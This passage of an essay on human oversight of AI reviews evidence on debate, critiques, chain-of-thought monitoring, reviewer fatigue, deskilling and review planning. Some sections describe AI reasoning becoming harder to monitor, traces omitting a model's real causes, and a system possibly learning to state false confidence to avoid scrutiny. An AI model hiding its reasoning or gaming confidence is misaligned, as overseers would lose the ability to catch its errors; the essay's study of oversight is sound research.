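| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Small groups after debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first and last rows were statistically significant. But the debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may only reflect a starting score that was low by chance. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for the debate and 80 for the adviser. With groups that small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

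The single adviser was also a weak baseline, because Carro and colleagues told it which answer to defend and half the time gave it the wrong one. Someone who always believed it would have scored 50%. An AI that chooses its own answer is usually right far more often. Five other AI models scored between 85% and 93% on the same questions without reading a debate, so people would have done much better by copying any of them. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method helped people more than a modern AI that simply argued for its own answer.

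Someone who copies an AI's answers never catches its errors, so debate might still be useful for deciding which answers need a closer look. Carro and colleagues found that people's confidence after a debate was some guide to their accuracy, since 74% of judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right, compared with 61% of all judgments. An organisation could accept the confident judgments and send the rest to someone with more expertise. Letting judges discuss a debate with one another did not improve their accuracy further.

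Debate did not consistently help when AI models were the judges. In panels of identical models, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a correct answer than an incorrect one. This raises some doubt about whether refuting a falsehood is easier than defending it, although the pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which also used AI judges, reports a more hopeful result. More capable judges reached the right answer more often, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the difficulty of the questions stayed the same, so the better judges may have known more of the answers.

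### Critiques and smaller questions

In a simpler arrangement, one AI produces the work and another writes a critique of it. If the critique is that a program will fail when two customers share an email address, an overseer can test this by creating two such customers, without needing to understand the rest of the program.

William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested AI critics on computer code. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, so they contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms. If the critic overlooks a bug, the lack of a warning may reassure the overseer, much as a "normal" label on a mammogram might reassure a radiologist.

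An AI system can also split a task into smaller questions that a person can answer. In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei described a way to train AI systems like this. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied a similar idea to summarising books. Their model summarised short sections and then combined the summaries, so people could judge each summary against a short text without reading the whole book. But a good summary of chapter two can still leave out a detail that becomes crucial in chapter thirty.

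Recchia and colleagues recently tested something similar with people in their second experiment. GPT-4 guided participants' research by breaking the job of checking its answer into smaller questions, but this guidance didn't help. The researchers also tried splitting answers without human judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided its own answers into separate facts, other software checked each fact with web searches, and Claude then gave a verdict. This was no more accurate than asking a model the original question directly.

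An overseer who checks each fact separately can miss an error in how the AI reasons from them. For example, an AI might state two legal rules correctly but apply the wrong one to the case, and a web search would confirm both rules without revealing the error. The overseer would also have to ask why the first rule applies and the second doesn't, which may require expertise she lacks.

It also matters who chooses the smaller questions. If the AI missed a bleed at the edge of the skull and also writes the questions, they may all be about the calcium deposit. An overseer who can't read a scan could still use a standard list, written by experts, of places where doctors look for bleeding, and ask what the AI found in each. The AI's account then couldn't narrow her search.

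### A trace may not show how the model reached its answer

An overseer who can't solve a problem herself may try to reconstruct the AI's reasoning by working through its trace until she can derive each step from the one before. But the trace may not show what led the model to its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave AI models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and the pattern rarely appeared in their explanations. Someone who reconstructed one of those explanations would have learned little about why the model chose A.

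Whether a trace shows how the model actually reached its answer matters less for a mathematical proof. If the assumptions are true and every step follows, the conclusion is true, however the model found it. But every reason in an argument for a diagnosis can be true and the diagnosis still wrong. If a trace leaves out the real cause of an answer, an overseer also can't use it to predict when the model will make the same mistake again.

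People also read traces for signs that a model intends harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends this as one safeguard among several, while warning that it misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as models change. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* provided some reassuring evidence. If models have trouble controlling what they write in their traces, they will also have trouble hiding things from a reader.

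Later results are less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found in tests that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the technical report on those tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

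One test measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Models that AISI had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. When a model solves a problem this way, an overseer has no written reasoning to reconstruct. She can ask for an explanation afterwards, but she can't tell from reading it whether it matches what the model did.

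The ability seems to grow as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models whose initial training made them better at predicting text could also reason better without written steps, and that some changes to the models' design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, could make it better at controlling what its trace contained. These abilities are only indirect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link with text prediction and calls on AI companies to publish their own figures.

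Training may reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding models for traces that carry more information about their final output. The method made traces easier to monitor in three models whose traces had become less useful after earlier training. It also helped automated monitors predict unsafe responses from models without this problem. But a trace can be highly informative about a model's answer and still contain the mistake that makes the answer wrong.

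## What reconstruction costs in time, fatigue and skill

Working out an answer usually takes longer than reading one. Students who typed data twice took about 11 minutes longer than those who checked it by eye. Physicians who answered before consulting GPT-4 took about a minute longer per case, though that difference could be due to chance.

Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose reconstruction adds one minute to each output and raises the catch rate by 20 percentage points. In 1,000 outputs with 100 errors, an overseer spends 1,000 extra minutes and catches 20 more errors, or 50 minutes for each. If the AI improves to 10 errors in 1,000, each extra catch takes more than eight hours. With one error in 1,000, it takes about 83 hours. The real times may be longer, because these figures assume that people check as well when errors are rare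 as when they are common, and research on attention gives reasons to doubt that.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, radar operators missed more signals the longer they kept watch. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a dial whose pointer moved in small regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. People who watched it for two hours noticed fewer of the double jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

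In 2008, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that this kind of watching is hard mental work, because people rate its workload as high and feel more stressed afterwards. Someone who reads AI output all day can therefore get tired without producing anything, so a fair comparison has to measure fatigue in reviewers as well as in people who reconstruct the reasoning.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that Mackworth's signals vanished in a moment, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on, which may make a difference. In 2024, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported on 360 experts who had read the mammograms of more than a million women in ordinary practice. As they worked through a batch of cases, the experts got faster and raised fewer false alarms, and they did not miss significantly more cancers. This is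 encouraging for people who review AI output at their own pace, but a batch takes much less than a working day.

There is little evidence on whether reconstruction would slow a decline in attention or tire people sooner. In the flight simulation, ten minutes of manual control improved people's later monitoring, but the sessions added up to only 90 minutes. A radiologist who has read 40 scans blind by lunchtime might be more alert than a colleague who has spent the morning reviewing the software's readings, or she might be more tired. No study comparing the two ways of working has followed overseers through whole shifts.

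A second problem is that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for objects in simulated airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. It also affects trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

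*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, but they did not become reliably worse at telling targets from everything else. The shift in their threshold was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data.

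People who raise their threshold for objecting aren't necessarily being careless. The table shows what happens as an overseer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 raises her threshold, c, if she judges 1,000 AI outputs and 10 of them are wrong.

| Threshold c | Errors caught, of 10 | False alarms | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 | 157 | 159 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 23 | 28 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

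If she wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible, signal detection theory gives her best threshold as

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong and ln is the natural logarithm. With p at 0.01, this is ln(99) / 2, or about 2.3, and she catches one error in ten. If half the outputs were wrong, her best threshold would be 0 and she would catch 84%. A better AI therefore gives her a good reason to stop objecting. For a threshold of 0 to be best when 1% of outputs are wrong, a missed error would have to do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm.

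In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the threshold rose more when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that nothing was there. In some experiments where people sorted items without feedback, they instead began counting borderline items as targets once clear ones became rare. Overseers of AI often get no immediate feedback, so they may become less reluctant to object than laboratory results suggest, and some might start flagging trivial faults. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%, so they are weak evidence about how people would oversee an AI that errs once in 1,000 outputs.

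Inattention may explain part of the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). This is compatible with a shift in threshold, because someone who answers "nothing there" without looking misses targets but also avoids false alarms, which partly resembles a higher threshold.

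The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Having two people search together did not help, and neither did forcing people to respond more slowly, which is a bad sign for designs that only impose a delay. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting catch trials, extra cases with a known target, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

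Reconstruction might reduce the problem by changing what the overseer searches for. A reviewer looks for AI errors, which may occur in 1% of outputs. An overseer who answers first only has to look for them where she and the AI disagree. Suppose the AI is right on 99% of yes-or-no questions, she is right on 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 59 questions in 1,000, and the AI is wrong on between nine and ten of those, or 16%. Given the prevalence effect, she should be readier to suspect the AI at 16% than at 1%, though this prediction still needs to be tested in an experiment. However, she is wrong in five out of six disagreements, and she may learn to defer to the AI. Answering first also doesn't help if what she has to find is itself rare, as brain bleeds may be.

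### What developers read and what they skip

Software developers who use coding agents already have more to review than they can read closely. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in summer 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. Some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

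When the agent finished, many developers checked something easier to review than the code. Several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. Others relied on test results because these were quicker to read, but this works only if the tests cover everything that matters. Many skimmed summaries and lists of changes.

They also tended to trust the agent where they knew least. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. They had read every line and said "they looked legit". Reading every line takes a lot of time but gives little protection to someone who doesn't know what a mistake would look like.

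The developers read more of the code when more was at stake. One approved every line for serious systems, because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's understanding of the code. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

Reviewing an agent's code also takes time and effort. One developer compared it to reading somebody else's handwriting, and another spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size. When an agent fixes a fault, it may also alter other parts of the code, so the developer has to review everything again.

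The developers did some reconstruction too, mostly before the agent started. They drafted plans with the agent and divided large tasks into small ones. One wrote the central piece of code whenever the agent kept misunderstanding the task. They hoped this would save them work later, but interviews can't show whether it did, or how many errors they missed.

Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four engineers use an agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. The engineers paid close attention while planning, but less once the agent began producing code. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first one did. Four people are too few for general conclusions, and a person can check a script without counting its functions. The engineers did look at the finished spreadsheet, which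 was a sensible test of the result but couldn't show how the script would handle an unusual file.

If agents produce code faster than people can review it, unreviewed changes pile up. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that large organisations were short of reviewers even before agents arrived. Figures on what has happened since are sparse. In 2025, Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reported on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests (proposed code changes) and took 91% longer to review them. Those teams may have differed in other ways. Review times also often include waiting, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading. In an early 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output when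 they could use AI. Developers now use much more capable agents, so neither study's figures describe current practice.

A small increase in review time can make a backlog much worse. Suppose a team reviews 40 changes a day and its agents produce 50. After five working days, 50 changes are waiting. If reconstruction makes each review take 25% longer, the team reviews only 32 a day, and 90 are waiting after the same five days. The manager may well drop the reconstruction requirement, or the reviewers may find a quick way to satisfy it.

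### When a required step becomes a routine

An employer can require an answer, a reason or a tick in a box, but can't be sure that any thought went into it. Nurses in the Sydney hospital were required to make independent checks, but almost none of their checks were independent. Computer alerts about drug safety have a similar problem. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of these alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right, but it also gave clinicians practice at dismissing alerts.

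People who are required to write an explanation can paste one instead. In 2017, Michael Wang and colleagues traced the origin of the text in more than 23,000 hospital progress notes. Clinicians had typed only 18% of it and copied 46%, and the rest came from other parts of the record. A doctor who pastes yesterday's note may still have thought carefully about the patient, but a reader can't tell from the note.

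Repetition can also make a response automatic. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes evidence that people who keep answering "absent" sometimes start to do so before they have noticed the target. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last response. Two years later, Michael Van Wert and colleagues found that people doing a harder task, similar to baggage screening, still missed many targets when they could correct themselves. An overseer who presses an "approve" button 200 times a day could easily develop the same habit, and so could one who usually types "no issues found" in a text box.

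People can also use AI to avoid the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran pilot studies in which some paid participants had to program without AI. In the first pilot, 35% of them used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter instructions. An overseer who has to answer before seeing the AI's answer could likewise get her own answer from a chatbot. If the chatbot ran on the same model as the system she was checking, their agreement would be very weak evidence that the system was right.

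Experiments on cognitive forcing have been too short to show how quickly people stop thinking about a required step. Buçinca and Malaya's sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and Ghosh and colleagues gave each person five tasks. A step that makes someone think on the fifth output may not do so on the five-hundredth, especially if they dislike it.

### Whether reviewers lose the ability to check

In their main experiment, Shen and Tamkin tested whether people learn less about a new tool when AI helps them use it. They had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

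The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Using AI saved no significant time. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding bugs, the skill closest to an overseer's, and smallest on questions about reading code. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them what can go wrong. They learned more even though four of the 26 ran out of time on the second task.

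Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
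| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The two people in the last row, who did something like careful review, scored highest. The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so better programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people learn only from code they write themselves.

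Even brief AI help can affect how people work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. One group answered questions with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while the other worked alone. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more questions to answer unaided. Participants could skip any question without penalty.

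| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second trial. The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and the AI could help weak participants meet that cutoff and stay in the sample. The second trial instead used a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved was 6 percentage points, compared with 16 in the first trial.

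Liu and colleagues worry that such effects will build up over years of use. But the participants who never had AI had also just had more practice solving problems alone, and no one earned extra money for correct answers. Those who had been getting instant answers may have decided that three more fraction problems weren't worth the effort, without having lost any skill. Retesting everyone a week later would help distinguish temporary reluctance from a lasting loss of skill.

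In the second trial, performance seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups could explain the result.

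Experienced people could also lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths in the bowel, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, that rate was 22.4% for the colonoscopies they did without AI.

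*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that using AI makes clinicians lose skills. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the drop in the Polish study. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

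The results on days with AI also suggest that something besides lost skill was involved. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. In earlier trials, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points, which should have more than made up for the loss. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

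A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was not significantly higher than their starting rate, so the AI helped them while they used it but had no clear lasting effect on their skill. The study could have missed a modest change in either direction, especially since some of the inexperienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

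The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians had lost it completely, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may fade once the AI is gone. Someone who has help on most days may look less carefully on the others. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive but kept their skills, and changing their working conditions might restore their performance without retraining.

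### Today's errors and next year's overseer

Reconstruction can help an overseer catch an error in the output she is checking, or it can preserve her ability to catch errors later. A method may do one without the other. Typing data twice removes nearly all the mistakes but probably teaches the typist very little. The programmers who learned Trio without AI were better at finding bugs afterward, but Shen and Tamkin didn't measure whether they would have caught more of an AI's errors that day.

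Some benefits of producing an answer yourself, such as remembering it better, show up later, so an employer who looks only at this month's catch rate could abandon useful practice. The opposite mistake is to justify reconstructing every output as training when a few cases a week might be enough to maintain the skill.

Practice also works best when people find out whether they were right, as Rowland's analysis of testing showed. An overseer who reconstructs a live case may not learn the right answer for months, if ever. She could find out immediately by working through old cases whose outcomes are known. If she can practise on old cases, reconstructing live ones has to catch enough errors to justify the time and effort.

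People who have never done the work without AI have the most to learn. The Polish doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience before the AI arrived, while a new overseer may start with none. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most junior software developers said they learned less deeply with AI. Twelve of the 13 accounts described AI answering questions about syntax, libraries and implementation, which left senior colleagues to answer questions about business rules and design. Those seniors now have fewer chances to notice what a junior doesn't understand.

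## Designing oversight when reviewer hours are limited

An employer usually has a fixed number of reviewer hours and more AI outputs than people can check thoroughly in that time. Reconstructing one output therefore means leaving others unread. One way to compare the options is by how many errors each minute of work catches:

errors caught per minute = (chance that the output is wrong × catch rate) ÷ minutes spent on it

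### Where a minute catches the most errors

Suppose an AI system produces 300 outputs a day, 15 of them wrong, and its overseers have 600 minutes a day between them. Reviewing an output takes 2 minutes and catches 30% of errors, while reconstructing the reasoning behind it takes 10 minutes and catches 60%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

An average output has a 5% chance of being wrong, so review catches 0.05 × 0.30 / 2 = 0.0075 errors a minute, and reconstruction catches 0.05 × 0.60 / 10 = 0.003. Reconstruction is worthwhile only if overseers can pick outputs that are much more likely than average to be wrong.

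| Use of the 600 minutes | Errors caught, of 15 |
|---|---|
| Review all 300 outputs | 4.5 |
| Reconstruct 60 chosen at random | 1.8 |
| Reconstruct the riskiest 60, which hold 60% of the errors | 5.4 |
| Reconstruct the riskiest 30 (40% of the errors) and review the next 150 (45%) | 5.6 |

Reconstructing the riskiest 60 outputs catches more errors than reviewing everything only if those 60 contain more than half of the errors. At exactly half, reconstruction would catch 15 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 4.5 errors, the same number as reviewing everything.

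The mixed plan does slightly better. Switching one output from review to reconstruction takes 8 extra minutes and raises the chance of catching an error in it by 30 percentage points. In that time, an overseer could review four other outputs, with a 30% catch rate for each. So reconstruction makes sense for an output that is more than four times as likely to be wrong as the ones that would go unread.

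The assumption that reconstruction doubles the catch rate is generous, since answering first raised the rate only slightly in the dog X-ray experiment and lowered it in the face-matching one. If reconstruction caught only 40% of errors, the riskiest 60 outputs would have to contain 75% of the errors for reconstruction to be worthwhile. The catch rates may also change with the plan, because the prevalence effect would probably make overseers object more readily when 15% of the outputs in a pile are wrong than when 5% are.

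### When a missed error costs more than a false alarm

Suppose review wrongly flags 2% of correct outputs and reconstruction flags 20%, because overseers who work out their own answers make mistakes too. Reviewing everything then produces 5.7 false alarms a day, and reconstructing the riskiest 60 produces 10.2. Reconstruction catches 0.9 more errors a day but raises 4.5 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed error does more than five times as much harm as a false alarm.

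The table gives the total daily harm, counting each false alarm as 1 and leaving out wages.

| Harm from one missed error | Accept everything unread | Review all 300 | Reconstruct the riskiest 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 29.4 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| 20 | 300.0 | 215.7 | 202.2 |

When missed errors do little harm, it is best not to check at all. Someone also has to resolve every flag, right or wrong. If each one takes 10 minutes, reviewing everything adds 102 minutes of work a day and reconstructing the riskiest 60 adds 156, more than a quarter of the overseers' time.

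Errors also differ in how much harm they do, so employers should rank outputs for review by the chance of an error multiplied by its harm. A €100,000 payment with a 1% chance of being wrong puts €1,000 at risk on average, compared with €50 for a €500 payment with a 10% chance.

### Letting the AI choose what people check

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, developed a method for finding the cheapest review plan that meets a required accuracy. In its simplest form, people check some of an AI agent's finished work and the rest goes through unread:

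overall accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of outputs that nobody reviews, a is the AI's accuracy on those, and h is the accuracy of the answers after human review.

The researchers applied the plan to 16 AI systems that answered 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a confidence level for each answer, and answers below a chosen level went to a reviewer. The researchers chose that level using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

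GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of questions correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. But to qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. The researchers had aimed for 81% when choosing the confidence level, to leave a safety margin. According to the formula, reaching 81% by reviewing randomly chosen answers would have required reviewing roughly 48% of them for either system. Ranking answers by confidence therefore reduced the amount of review for both systems, but by about twice as much for Sonnet 5.

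In this test, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review would produce the right answer 90% of the time and did not have people review any answers. That rate is probably optimistic for cases that are hard for the AI. In the face-matching experiment, people made more than twice as many mistakes on the pairs that the AI got wrong.

Relying on the overseen AI to rank its own work is a weak point because the errors it is confident about go to the bottom of the list. If the AI missed the thin layer of blood on the brain scan, it may be as confident as it would be about a healthy patient. In the model above, suppose the 60 outputs the AI ranks as riskiest contain only 40% of the errors. Reconstructing those 60 catches 3.6 errors, fewer than reviewing everything. Nobody looks at the outputs containing the other nine errors, so the employer wouldn't notice that the ranking had failed.

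Training could make the problem worse, because a system rewarded for getting its work accepted could learn to state high confidence to avoid scrutiny. Confidence ratings can also be too coarse to use. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence levels across all the cases, which left few possible cutoffs for deciding which cases to review.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against assuming that automated systems will hand over the cases they can't handle. It also describes a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Because the system hadn't detected the truck, it couldn't alert the driver that it needed help.

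Employers can instead rank outputs by facts that don't depend on the AI's opinion of its work, such as the amount of money involved, whether the action is reversible, and whether the type of case is unfamiliar. A critique from a different AI could also help, though the two models may miss the same errors. Whatever the ranking, reviewers should also check a random sample of the lowest-ranked outputs to find out whether the ranking has failed.

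### Solving a random sample again

An employer can estimate what reviewers miss by having someone redo a random sample of the AI's tasks from the original materials, without seeing the AI's answers or the reviewers' decisions. Someone else then decides which answer is right where they differ.

The second solver will also miss some errors, but the employer can allow for that with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the second solver finds nine errors, three of which the reviewers had already flagged. If the two checks miss errors independently, this suggests that review catches about a third of all errors, counting those that neither check found. Some errors are hard for anyone to catch, so this estimate will tend to be too high.

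Because errors are rare, the sample gives only a rough estimate of reviewers' catch rate. With the numbers above, solving six outputs a day takes an hour, a tenth of the available time. After ten working weeks, the sample contains 300 outputs and about 15 errors, of which the second solver has found nine. If reviewers had caught three of those nine, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from 7% to 70%. In Jarmak's example, a sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Taking more of the sample from risky outputs yields more errors, but the employer then has to correct for this when calculating the overall rate.

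The EDPS identifies two problems with checking only a sample of decisions when a system makes too many for people to check them all. By the time someone examines a decision, it may already have done harm. People whose cases are not in the sample also have no protection, which is especially serious if the system makes more mistakes about a small group that the sample barely covers. The EDPS recommends sampling from all the affected groups and checking more cases when the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

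Both problems matter less if reviewers use a sample only to measure how well another check is working, though the measurement helps future cases only if somebody acts on it.

### Planting errors

Airport security uses Threat Image Projection, which shows screeners fictional threats at unpredictable times as they check X-ray images. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed each one. The EDPS recommends it as a model for keeping overseers of automated systems alert, but gives no figures on how well it works.

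Planted errors may help just by making errors less rare. If the employer in the example adds 15 a day, the share of wrong outputs rises from 5% to 9.5%. For an overseer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 who wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible, the best threshold for objecting then falls from 1.47 to 1.13, which raises her catch rate from 32% to 45%. Each day she catches about two more real errors and raises about three more false alarms. Reviewing the planted outputs takes her 30 minutes a day.

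The reviewer has become more willing to object but no better at telling correct answers from errors. This is consistent with the effect of bursts of frequent targets in baggage screening, though the results of catch trials in breast screening were less encouraging.

Planted errors may be more useful for measurement. In ten weeks, the employer would collect 750 of them, enough to estimate a catch rate of 30% to within about 3 points. But the estimate applies only to the kinds of error the employer thought to plant. Feedback has a similar limit, as Bahner and colleagues' experiment with missed alarms showed. Employers could reduce this problem by planting real errors from earlier samples. They also need software that reliably removes every planted error before anyone acts on it, so that no false result stays in a patient's record.

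### Recording a first answer or asking about one step

For outputs with a short answer, such as a dose or a date, an employer can have reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer and have software compare the two, as in double data entry. The EDPS suggests that this can reduce automation bias in work that isn't urgent, but the experimental evidence is mixed.

The EDPS mentions that recorded first answers can also reveal automation bias. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. They may have deferred to the system or reached the same conclusion themselves. If they had recorded their own assessments first, the auditors could have checked how often officers changed their minds and whether they did so more often when the system was right.

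An overseer can save time by answering only one question that the conclusion depends on. In the kidney injury example, the AI has to find the patient's earlier level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and compare it with the level after the scan. The overseer could look up the earlier level herself before seeing the AI's figure. If this takes 3 minutes, she has to catch 45% of errors to catch as many per minute as she would by reviewing, which catches 30% in 2 minutes.

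Whether answering one well-chosen question can help a reviewer catch an AI's errors depends on where the errors are. For example, looking up the earlier creatinine level won't reveal that the AI used the wrong time for the scan. The question should be based on past errors rather than chosen by the AI, and it should change from time to time. No experiment has tested whether reviewers catch more errors this way than by plain review. The closest evidence is Ghosh and colleagues' test of questions about an AI's assumptions, but its results are too inconsistent to settle this.

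The EDPS also describes "awareness checkpoints", brief tasks that test whether an operator is still paying attention, such as a question about an imaginary situation or a simulated fault. These can reveal that an operator has stopped paying attention, but one who passes may still not have checked the output in front of her.

### Dividing the work between people

A second reviewer looks like a bargain in the simple model. If two people review an output independently and each catches 30% of errors, together they catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. That takes 4 minutes, while one reconstruction takes 10 and catches 60%. (Reviewing every output once is still better than reviewing a random half of them twice, which would catch 3.8 errors.)

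But this depends on reviewers missing different errors. Suppose that only 40% of errors are visible to someone reading the AI's answer and explanation, and that each reviewer catches three-quarters of those. One reviewer catches 30% of all errors, two catch 37.5%, and no number of reviewers can catch more than 40%. Somebody has to look at the original materials to find the rest.

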